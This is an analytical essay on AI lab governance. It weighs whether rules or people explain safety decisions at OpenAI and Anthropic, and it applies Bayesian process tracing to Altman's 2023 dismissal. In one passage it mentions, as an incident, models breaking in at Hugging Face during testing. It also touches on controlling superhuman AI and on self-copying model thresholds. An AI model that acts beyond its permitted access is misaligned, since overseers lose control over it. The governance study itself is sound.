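After OpenAI dismissed and rehired Altman in November 2023, new directors replaced most of the old ones. The nonprofit still controlled the company, and its charter still put the mission first. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) says the new directors "seem less worried about catastrophic harms". It also reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left within about eleven months, and that OpenAI had largely dismantled their teams.

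The best known of these was the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team, which Leike co-led, in May 2024. Aleksander Madry was OpenAI's head of preparedness, responsible for judging how dangerous new models are. In 2024, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI moved him to a job on AI reasoning, with safety as a related part of the work.

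Releases give a less clear picture. OpenAI published its safety document for GPT-4 on the day of release in March 2023. It released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish the equivalent document until August. When it released o1-preview that September, the safety document appeared the same day. With GPT-4o, the effect of a competitor's plans could also be mistaken for an effect of new directors, because OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference.

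The firmest conclusion from 2024 is that a charter that put the mission first, under a nonprofit board, was not enough to keep the safety teams together. Caputo's description of the company's internal rules suggests why. The chief executive had to consult the board, but did not need its approval, when appointing the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a model's risks. The group's members changed every year, and the written policy did not protect them from removal. The board also depended on this group for information about risks. So the charter gave the directors power over Altman but left the safety staff under his control, and a change in the directors' attitude could matter a great deal.

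It is much less certain that the new directors caused the departures. The strongest alternative explanation is that the failed dismissal of Altman did. Researchers who had counted on the board to restrain him had just watched it fail, and many of them might have left even if every old director had stayed. The departures and the new board would then both be results of the same struggle. Former staff have since given their reasons for leaving, in court and elsewhere, and these may be better evidence than the dates for deciding between the two explanations.

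Commercial growth could also have caused the departures. Caputo writes that by October 2024 OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. The Amodeis and several other researchers had already left in 2020, in part because they thought the company was putting commercial success ahead of safety. To judge the "almost half" figure, we would also need to know how many of OpenAI's other researchers left over the same months.

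Anthropic is a poor comparison company here, though the obvious one, because it hired some of the people who left OpenAI. If ten safety researchers move from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's total falls by ten and Anthropic's rises by ten. Difference in differences would then give −20, twice OpenAI's actual loss.

OpenAI also changed some of its rules in 2024. It created the Safety and Security Committee, and the memorandum signed with the California Attorney General (2025) traces the committee's powers to a resolution the board passed on 15 September 2024. Under the new directors, then, OpenAI lost safety staff but also adopted a stronger formal check on releases. The directors could seem to care less about safety than the old board if judged only by the departures, or more if judged only by the resolutions.

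### OpenAI's new rules since October 2025

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 while Altman stayed in charge, but this is a limited test of the effect of new rules under the same chief executive, because some of the most important rules were not new. The memorandum says the safety committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases, and describes the committee's right of approval as consistent with existing practice.

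According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize opposition to the restructuring, saw this authority and the mission-only rule for safety decisions as "silver linings" in the terms. The mission-only rule is less of a change than it appears, because the nonprofit's board already owed its duty to the mission on every question. The restructuring kept that standard for safety but let the company's directors weigh stockholders' interests on other matters.

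The biggest change limited OpenAI's freedom to abandon these arrangements. The company and the foundation agreed to put the committee's right of approval into a contract and send it to California's attorney general. The attorney general must get advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

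OpenAI must also give the foundation the staff and research it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This could give the safety committee the staff it appears to lack, if the foundation's directors are willing to insist.

There is little evidence about the effects. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was surely an attempt to do so, though it failed. Kolter later testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, but without their dates, we can't tell whether either request came after the restructuring. The models' break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July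 2026, suggests that the new rules don't reliably prevent failures during testing, but we don't know whether the old ones would have done better.

It isn't clear which period should count as "before" OpenAI's restructuring. According to Delaware News, the state's attorney general began her review on 9 October 2024, so for the year before the restructuring, OpenAI knew that officials who could obstruct its plans were examining its commitment to safety. It may have been unusually careful that year, and if so, comparing that year with the period afterward would understate the effect of the new rules.

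If OpenAI has become more cautious since October 2025, the strongest rival explanation is that its models have become more dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* mentions that OpenAI gave a new coding model a "high" risk rating for cybersecurity early in 2026. Any management might test such a model for longer, whatever the company's charter said. Anthropic can't serve as an unchanged comparison because it rewrote its safety policy and gained new directors during the same months.

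The case therefore supports only a modest inference, because OpenAI made an existing practice harder to undo, and even valuable rules might have produced no visible change in the first year. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test of a public benefit commitment comes when it is costly. For OpenAI, that test would come if the committee wanted to stop a profitable release and the company objected.

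### Anthropic's trust and its safety policy

At Anthropic, the founders stayed while the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained more say over the board. Vas Narasimhan became a director on 14 April 2026, which gave the trust's appointees a majority (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). If the trust makes Anthropic more cautious, one might expect the company's safety policy to stay as strict or become stricter as the trust's influence grows.

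Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It tied safeguards to a model's abilities, so Anthropic would have to pause if its models became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. The table gives the main changes.

| Revision | What it loosened | What it tightened |
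|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer gaps between full assessments; no automatic safeguards once a model can copy itself and adapt; no advance board approval of tests | New threshold for models that speed up AI research; written reports on risks and safeguards; more outside input |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for models that could help state weapons programs |
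| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing notable |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to keep risk acceptably low whatever competitors do | Regular public risk reports; published safety goals; outside review in some cases |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Nothing notable | States that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Nothing notable | The trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings |
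| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; the direction is unclear | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff; narrower definition of a dramatic speed-up in AI research | Anthropic must disclose when it has cut material from a public risk report |

Some of the loosening looks like ordinary correction. In 2024, Anthropic said that testing every three months had taken time its teams could have spent improving the tests. The May 2025 revision is harder to see that way, because it relaxed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic explained the change by saying that the dangers in question didn't depend much on insiders stealing the model.

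Version 3.0 made the largest change. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit" to following, on its own, the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. It argued that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, those companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

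The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose any revision. The board must approve it "in consultation with the LTBT" (the trust). The trustees are therefore entitled to give an opinion, but they can block a revision only through the directors they elect.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether to go ahead with a model. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, also describes this requirement. The requirement is closer to a veto than anything known from the company's charter, though the board could remove it after consulting the trustees.

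The timing partly fits the idea that the trust matters. Version 3.0 took effect seven weeks before the trust's appointees gained a board majority, and the revision that strengthened the trust came fifteen days after they did. They lost that majority in May, when Jay Kreps's resignation left them as three of the six sitting directors. Version 3.2 is the only revision that certainly took effect while the trust's appointees were a majority.

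However, one revision is very little evidence. Anthropic may have been preparing it well before April, and the written procedure required management to propose it. The trust may also have been entitled to a majority for some time before it filled the seats, in which case 14 April marks a decision by the trustees rather than a change in the rules.

Little is known about what the trustees have done. They have elected directors, chosen new trustees, including Ben Bernanke in July 2026, and contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026). Anthropic has not published what they said when it consulted them about version 3.0, so they may have objected or may have found the argument about competitors convincing. Anthropic says the trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic", so the selection problem continues even though the founders no longer appoint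 trustees directly.

We can infer from this sequence that neither the founders' continued presence nor the trust's growing influence was enough to preserve the original promise to pause. The trust may still have had an effect, since Anthropic might have adopted a weaker policy without it.

Competition is the strongest rival explanation for the loosening, and the one Anthropic gives. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar promises. Those companies have no trust like Anthropic's, so by this comparison the trust made no detectable difference to whether the promise lasted. The comparison is a very rough difference in differences because the promises were not identical and the companies watch one another. Anthropic had the best reputation for safety, so its retreat might have made it easier for the others to retreat.

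A company can be just as careful under a looser policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes safety goals that it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident of reaching it, and judged the result itself. Its success shows that it did some useful safety work without a binding rule, but is poor evidence of what it would do if a goal conflicted with a release.

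### People who moved between companies

If people made similar decisions after changing employers, that would suggest that the person matters, as in Bertrand and Schoar's study of managers. But AI has few senior people to follow, and most of them changed responsibilities when they changed jobs.

Anthropic's founders are the most important example. In 2019, while future Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei was one of OpenAI's research leaders, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. In 2022 Anthropic held back a working chatbot, and OpenAI released ChatGPT first. Both decisions fit the idea that the founders took their caution with them. But Amodei didn't run OpenAI, and other people there may have been just as cautious about GPT-2.

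Anthropic's founders still led the company in 2026 when it gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The same people have thus made different choices under different commercial pressure, which suggests that conviction alone doesn't determine what a leader will do. Someone who knew only what they did in 2019 and 2022 might have expected them to be more cautious.

Amodei left OpenAI even though he had written most of its charter, so presumably he didn't think the charter would be enough to make the company behave as he wanted under its existing leadership. He then became chief executive of a company whose rules he and his co-founders chose, so the move changed both the rules and his authority.

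Movers are also not a random sample of staff. In a company with 100 researchers, 20 might feel so strongly about caution that they would leave over it and would be cautious anywhere, while the other 80 follow whatever rules their employer sets. If only the 20 move, an observer will see them being equally cautious at both companies and conclude that rules hardly matter, even though rules determine how cautious the other 80 are.

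In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", The Decoder reports. The appointment is a poor test of whether one person can bring Anthropic's approach to safety to OpenAI. Scandinaro had been at Anthropic only since May 2025, as a member of its technical staff, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Brings in Ex-Anthropic Talent Ahead of Launch of Powerful AI Systems* (2026). Before that he spent more than two and a half years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. His decisions at OpenAI can't be compared with earlier ones at Anthropic, because there is no public record of safety decisions he made there.

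If OpenAI's testing has become stricter since he arrived, his influence is one possible reason, along with the rules of October 2025 and the greater danger of the models. But OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, before it chose him. A company that wants stricter testing will look for someone likely to provide it, just as boards seem to choose chief executives whose style suits the change they want. The strongest rival explanation is therefore that OpenAI had already decided to be more careful and would have done so with any capable candidate in the post.

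Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). As a trustee he could not have a financial stake in the company, but as an executive he can. In principle, comparing his judgments before and after the move could show how much that independence matters, but the trustees' deliberations are private. His move also raises the possibility that a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic will hesitate to oppose its management, even without owning shares.

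## Tracing a single decision: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Social scientists use process tracing to work out how a single event came about, much as a detective would. The method suits the study of AI companies because it works with one case. It needs a lot of detail, and more is available about OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman than about most safety decisions because several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit.

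### Four kinds of test

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines process tracing as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator writes down the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and then looks for them. The order matters because someone who has already seen the evidence can make almost any explanation fit it.

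Some traces are much more informative than others. Collier, building on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, describes four tests:

- A straw in the wind makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. Dario Amodei said he could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, which fits the view that he refused out of conviction. But a chief executive who was mainly afraid of losing staff might have said the same.
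- An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing proves little. If the restructuring of October 2025 had caused OpenAI's interest in military work, that interest would have begun afterwards. OpenAI had already changed its policy to allow military uses in January 2024, so the explanation fails.
- A smoking gun strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does little damage. SoftBank's threat to cut its investment by $10 billion unless OpenAI removed its caps on profit comes close to one, for the view that investors helped bring about the removal. If nobody had found an explicit threat, investors might still have applied pressure in private.
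- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. Usually only simple questions allow this. If someone claimed that Altman had resigned in November 2023, the board's vote to dismiss him would settle the matter.

Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dog does nothing while someone takes a racehorse from its stable. He counts even this famous clue as a straw in the wind, because it suggests that the dog knew the intruder but doesn't prove who the intruder was.

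The tests differ in how probable a trace is under each explanation. The table uses invented probabilities for one explanation and one rival. The last two columns show the number by which an investigator should multiply the odds in favor of the explanation.

| Test | Chance of the trace if the explanation is true | Chance if the rival is true | Multiply odds by, if found | Multiply odds by, if missing |
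|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

These multipliers are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

### The Bayesian version

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think investigators should drop the four labels and work with likelihood ratios directly, because evidence varies in degree and not in type. They use the odds form of Bayes' rule:

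P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are two explanations, and E is the evidence. P(E|H₁) is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true. The formula multiplies the odds before considering the evidence by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterward. If the two explanations are equally likely at first and the evidence is three times as probable under the first, the odds become 3 to 1 in its favor. To estimate each probability, Fairfield and Charman advise investigators to imagine a world where the explanation is true and ask how surprising the evidence would be.

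This is hard to do for a vague alternative such as "not H₁". Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect whose glove turns up at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence of guilt. It is much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have taken the glove and planted it. We can't say how likely the glove would be to turn up if the first suspect were innocent until we specify who else might have done it.

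They show the same thing with a real case from Fairfield's research. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield attributes this to the president's public challenge to the opposition over inequality during an election campaign. Two rival explanations were that Chile's party system encourages consensus and that the subsidy had become less valuable to the opposition's wealthy supporters.

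Officials told Fairfield that the governing coalition had considered ending the subsidy several times before but had always given up because the right resisted. The party system hadn't changed in the meantime, so this counts heavily against the consensus explanation. Fairfield and Charman put the ratio at 1,000 to 1 against that explanation, but at only about 2 to 1 against the explanation about the subsidy's declining value.

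Fairfield and Charman prefer to express such ratios in decibels, the unit for loudness, because people find it easier to judge very large and very small differences on a logarithmic scale. The formula is 10 × log₁₀ of the likelihood ratio, so 10 to 1 is 10 decibels and 1,000 to 1 is 30. An investigator can then add the decibels for each piece of evidence instead of multiplying the ratios. In sound, people barely notice a change of 3 decibels, while 30 is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive at around 30 decibels. The smoking gun in the table, at about 15, falls short of that.

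The investigator also has to judge each new piece of evidence in light of what they have already counted. Fairfield and Charman explain this with an urn that holds two red marbles and one black one. Someone draws a marble, puts it aside without looking, and draws another. The chance that the first marble is red is 2/3, but if the second is black, the first must be red. The second draw didn't affect the first marble, but it changes what we should believe about that marble's color. In the same way, two news articles that repeat one witness's story provide little more evidence than one.

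Testimony needs similar care. The evidence is that someone made a statement, not that the statement is true. Fairfield and Charman therefore ask how likely the person would have been to make it under each explanation, given what that person knew and stood to gain.

### From the dismissal to the return

In late 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ran OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent directors who didn't work there.

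Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He set out his case in a 52-page document that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, according to Fortune (2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he says he sent it only to the independent directors because they were the ones he was talking to.

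Toner testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding some of his concerns (Click2Houston, 2026). She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, and said there was "no one single cause".

On 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. Altman asked how he could help. This account comes from *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a retelling of Karen Hao's book about OpenAI in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志. In its announcement, the board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that OpenAI was structured to advance its mission.

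The board made Murati interim chief executive. She soon began trying to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志, and Sutskever signed too. The board agreed to take Altman back four days after dismissing him, and on the fifth day he was chief executive again, with a mostly new board.

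Asking whether rules or people explain what happened raises three questions, which may have different answers: why the board was able to dismiss Altman, why it chose to, and why it had to take him back.

### Why the board was able to act

The rules explain most of this, because the nonprofit's directors could remove the chief executive without asking any investor. Ordinary boards can also dismiss chief executives, but stockholders can replace those boards. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had no seat on its board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so the same directors with the same complaints could not have removed him against his will.

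The board could still use its powers only if a majority of directors were willing to. Brockman was Altman's ally, so all four of the other directors had to agree. If one of them had sided with Altman, the vote would have been tied at three each. The directors had extensive formal power, but whether they could use it depended on who held one or two seats.

Because the board had independent directors, Sutskever could also approach people who had a vote on Altman's job but didn't report to him. If the board had consisted entirely of executives, his 52 pages would probably have reached Altman much sooner.

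### Why the directors used their power

The cause of this choice is much less clear. Suppose we compare three explanations, each of which makes a claim about other directors and about other rules:

- R, for rules: any conscientious directors would have dismissed Altman under OpenAI's rules, but not under those of an ordinary company.
- P, for people: these particular directors would have dismissed him under either set of rules, and most other directors would not have done so under either.
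- J, for both jointly: it took these directors and these rules.

We start by giving each a probability of one third, then consider two pieces of evidence. All the likelihoods below are illustrative.

The first piece of evidence is the year that passed between Sutskever's first concerns and the dismissal. He was a director throughout, with the same duty to the mission as the others. If any conscientious director would have acted under these rules, it is odd that he took so long, so the probability of this evidence under R is perhaps 0.2. A long delay is less surprising if the decision depended on particular people, who had to make up their minds and find one another. That suggests a probability of 0.6 under both P and J.

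The second is that the directors appealed to the mission. The board's announcement did so, and Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. Under R and J, the directors acted partly because of their duty to the mission, so they would very likely have mentioned it, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. Under P, they would have acted even without that duty, and could have complained only about lying and chaos. They might still have mentioned the mission because everyone at OpenAI talked about it, so 0.4 seems reasonable.

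| | R: rules | P: people | J: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A year of concerns without action | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An appeal to the mission | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| The two likelihoods multiplied | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Final probability | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The products add up to 0.88, and dividing each by 0.88 gives the last row. The joint explanation comes out ahead, but only by 3 to 1 (4.8 decibels) over the rules explanation and 2 to 1 (3 decibels) over the people explanation. In Fairfield and Charman's comparison with sound, the first difference is nearly "clearly noticeable" and the second is barely noticeable.

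The next table shows what happens if we change one thing at a time.

| Change | R: rules | P: people | J: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| The year's delay has a probability of 0.6 under R, not 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| The appeal to the mission has a probability of 0.8 under P, not 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| J starts at 0.2, and R and P at 0.4 each | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
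| Someone counts the year's delay twice by mistake | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

A reasonable person could make the first of these changes. Sutskever had been concerned for a year, but the other directors may have heard about his concerns only near the end. One director can't dismiss a chief executive, so the delay might reflect the time it took to assemble a majority and be only weak evidence of how conscientious directors behave once they know. But if Sutskever was waiting for Altman's friends to leave the board, the delay would again suggest that it mattered who the directors were.

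The change to the second number is also defensible. Almost anyone who fires the head of a company with a famous mission will invoke the mission. Sutskever testified two and a half years later, in a trial about whether OpenAI had betrayed that mission, so he had a reason to bring it up. In the same trial he said that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He was talking about the company's later restructuring, but the remark fits someone who acts on a purpose and cares less about the rules meant to serve it.

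Lowering J's starting probability corrects for an advantage built into the example. J accounts for each piece of evidence as well as the better of the two simpler explanations, so if all three started with equal probability, J could never become less probable than either of them. Explanations that combine several causes often have this flexibility. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) recommend comparing simple explanations first, and adding complicated ones only if the evidence suggests they would explain much more.

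The double-counting error in the last row would be easy to make, because The Star and Bloomberg Government both reported the year's delay from the same testimony. The overlap is subtler in Toner's statement that Sutskever's approach to the others was a starting point. Once we know that he had spent a year gathering proof, it is hardly surprising that he was the one who brought it to them, so her statement should do little to change the odds that an individual set things in motion.

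A fourth explanation is that any conscientious board, at any company, might dismiss a chief executive it had stopped believing. This fits the announcement rather well, since the board complained about candor and not about any particular model. Fairfield and Charman say that an investigator who thinks of a new explanation should start again with new prior probabilities. If we give all four explanations a starting probability of 0.25, and the new one likelihoods of 0.2 for the delay and 0.4 for the appeal to the mission, the results are 0.17 for R, 0.25 for P, 0.50 for J and 0.08 for the new explanation. Its probability is low mainly because of the delay, so it would rise if the other directors turned out to have acted soon after they heard.

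This possibility affects whether the dismissal was a safety decision at all. Murati's testimony suggests that it was at least partly one. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said under oath that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been "misunderstandings". Whether or not these witnesses can be trusted, a board that relies on its chief executive for information about risk can't do much about safety if it doesn't believe him.

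### The objection that the numbers are arbitrary

Nobody can say why the year's delay should have a probability of 0.2 under the rules explanation rather than 0.3. The political scientist Sherry Zaks is the method's best-known critic. In *Updating Bayesian(s)* (2020), Zaks examined its supporters' claims, including that it makes scholars take rival explanations seriously and protects them against confirmation bias, and concluded that the method in its current form introduces more bias than it corrects.

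Arbitrary numbers could make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an investigator has five weak pieces of evidence and a favorite explanation, and generously judges each piece to be twice as probable under that explanation as under the alternative. If the odds start even, they become 2⁵, or 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. Yet none of the five pieces would persuade a skeptic, and the investigator may not notice having leaned the same way each time.

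Fairfield and Charman had largely conceded the point about numbers, writing that assigning them involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and can hide ambiguity behind false precision. They also found the full method laborious. Their analysis of six pieces of evidence on the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

In their reply to Zaks, Bennett and colleagues say that some of the trouble comes from badly stated explanations. Zaks had discussed whether people join rebellions out of greed or grievance, when both could be true. Bennett and colleagues would replace claims like "greed matters" with distinct explanations: mainly greed, mainly grievance, or greedy leaders who exploit their followers' grievances. Only one of these can be right about a given rebellion. R, P and J follow the same pattern.

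This is a good answer to the worry about overlapping explanations, but the numbers are still arbitrary. To address that, Fairfield and Charman recommend trying different starting probabilities and likelihoods to see how extreme they would have to be before the conclusion changed. In the Chilean case, a skeptic would need very strong prior doubts or a very different reading of the evidence to reject the conclusion. In the OpenAI case, changing one number from 0.2 to 0.6 removes the joint explanation's lead. Zaks's worry is therefore serious here, and no one should cite 0.55 as a finding.

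The exercise is more useful for locating a disagreement, which Fairfield and Charman consider one of its best uses. Two people who differ only over the 0.2 know that they next need to find out when each independent director first learned of Sutskever's concerns.

### Why the board took Altman back

OpenAI's rules and directors were the same on 21 November as on 17 November, so neither can explain by itself why the board reversed its decision in between. But the pressure from outside the boardroom had changed very quickly.

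A director who voted to reinstate Altman while still thinking him dishonest probably yielded to pressure. The main rival explanation is that the directors realized they had been wrong about him, but in that case we would expect them to withdraw their accusations. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, but he and Toner both repeated the substance of their complaints under oath in 2026. According to Fortune, Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

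Staff and Microsoft each made the other's pressure more effective. The employees' threat to leave was credible because Altman was going to Microsoft and they expected they could follow him. Hiring Altman would have been worth much less to Microsoft without the 700 people who said they would come too. There is therefore little point in asking whether staff or Microsoft mattered more.

Altman's personal position also mattered. 中国企业家杂志 describes how he began courting Microsoft's chief executive in 2018, when OpenAI needed far more money than donations could supply, and how the company got its first $1 billion. By 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft, and the board could not take away the relationships Altman had built there, even if it removed him as chief executive.

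Murati may have been the most influential individual in the reversal. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realizing that the outcome depended on her. But more than 90% of the staff signed the letter, so her signature can't have been essential by the end, though it may have been at the start. The order and times of the signatures would help to show how much influence she had. If most people signed before they knew where she stood, her influence was smaller than she or Toner suggested.

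Murati and Sutskever had both raised concerns about Altman, and both then signed the employee letter calling for his return. Their opinion of him apparently hadn't changed much, but the risk of acting on it had grown from a few awkward weeks to the possible end of the company.

The rules did contribute to the reversal in one respect, by giving control to a nonprofit board that didn't answer to employees or investors, though both groups held claims on the profits. Sutskever, for example, estimated in 2026 that his claim was worth about $7 billion, ABC7 News reports. He had a vote because he was also a director. Nearly everyone else who stood to lose money if the company collapsed had no vote on the decision that might cause the collapse, but they could still quit or withhold money. If staff had held no shares, a board with the same formal powers might have faced a smaller revolt.

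The rules allowed the directors to keep Shear and let most of the company leave, and a more stubborn board might have done so. But that would have left them with almost nobody to carry out the safety mission. Outside pressure is therefore the best explanation for the reversal. This explanation would be doubtful if the directors' messages showed that they had decided, before the letter and Microsoft's offer, to bring Altman back.

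### Traces that would separate rules from people

Most of what we know about November 2023 comes from people who were explaining their own actions years later. Internal documents from the time would usually be better evidence, because the people who wrote them had less reason to think about how a jury or the public would see them. The table lists some kinds of evidence that would distinguish the effects of rules from those of people in future cases.

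| Trace | What it would favor | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A committee vetoes a release that the chief executive has asked for in writing | Rules | The chief executive may privately have hoped for a veto |
| Private legal advice tells directors that only one choice is lawful, and they take it reluctantly | Rules | Directors can shop around for the advice they want |
| Private legal advice says that either choice is lawful, and directors take the cautious, costly one | People | Staff or customers may have demanded caution |
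| The company amends a rule soon after it obstructs a decision | People or outside pressure, over rules | The rule may really have been badly designed |
| The company makes the same costly choice after replacing its chief executive and most directors | Rules | It may have hired people with similar convictions |

A recorded veto would be nearly conclusive evidence that rules changed a safety decision. The delays that Zico Kolter described in court are weaker evidence, because OpenAI's management didn't resist them and might have waited anyway.

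In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed its security standard just before first applying it to a model, a partial example of an amended rule. Internal messages from before the deadline would help in judging the company's technical explanation, especially if they showed whether anyone had proposed the change for that reason before it became urgent.

### Registers of decisions

At present outsiders see documents like these only when somebody sues or leaks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that AI companies write down their important decisions before acting on them and publish a summary. Each entry would record:

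- the source of the evidence
- any objections that people raised in advance, with their names
- the person who made the decision
- whether anyone could still stop or undo it
- the eventual outcome

The entry would name the person responsible for the decision, and the public would be able to see whether that person had overridden a warning. An independent supervisor would read the full record and keep the names of those who objected confidential, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

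Rosenbacke and colleagues want the register to cover more than releases, since a release comes at the end of what may be hundreds of smaller decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor. They also want each company to publish a map of who holds which power and who can override whom. One company could start doing this alone, without giving away technical secrets or slowing down.

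Their aim is accountability, but a register would also help show whether rules or people explain safety decisions. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure, ahead of the number of times someone blocked a decision. That count would include cases that never reach a courtroom or a newspaper. If the entries also noted whether the challenger had formal power to block the decision, readers could compare how often formal and informal objections succeeded. A register would also have made Murati's story about the safety board easy to check, because it would have shown whether the lawyers had cleared the model.

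But registers have weaknesses as evidence. People write differently when they expect outsiders to read the result, and a company could log an objection only after it had already decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They also acknowledge that personal exposure can push people toward the decision that is easiest to defend. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in the idea catching on.

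A register might also have made the events of November 2023 less likely. Sutskever kept his document from the full board, which included Altman. If the rules had required him to log his complaints where Altman could read them, he might never have written them down. The proposal would have protected him better, because only the supervisor would have seen the full entry. The entry could also have recorded when the other directors first heard his complaints, which would show whether they had hesitated for a year or acted almost as soon as they knew.

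## What insiders say, in court and in public

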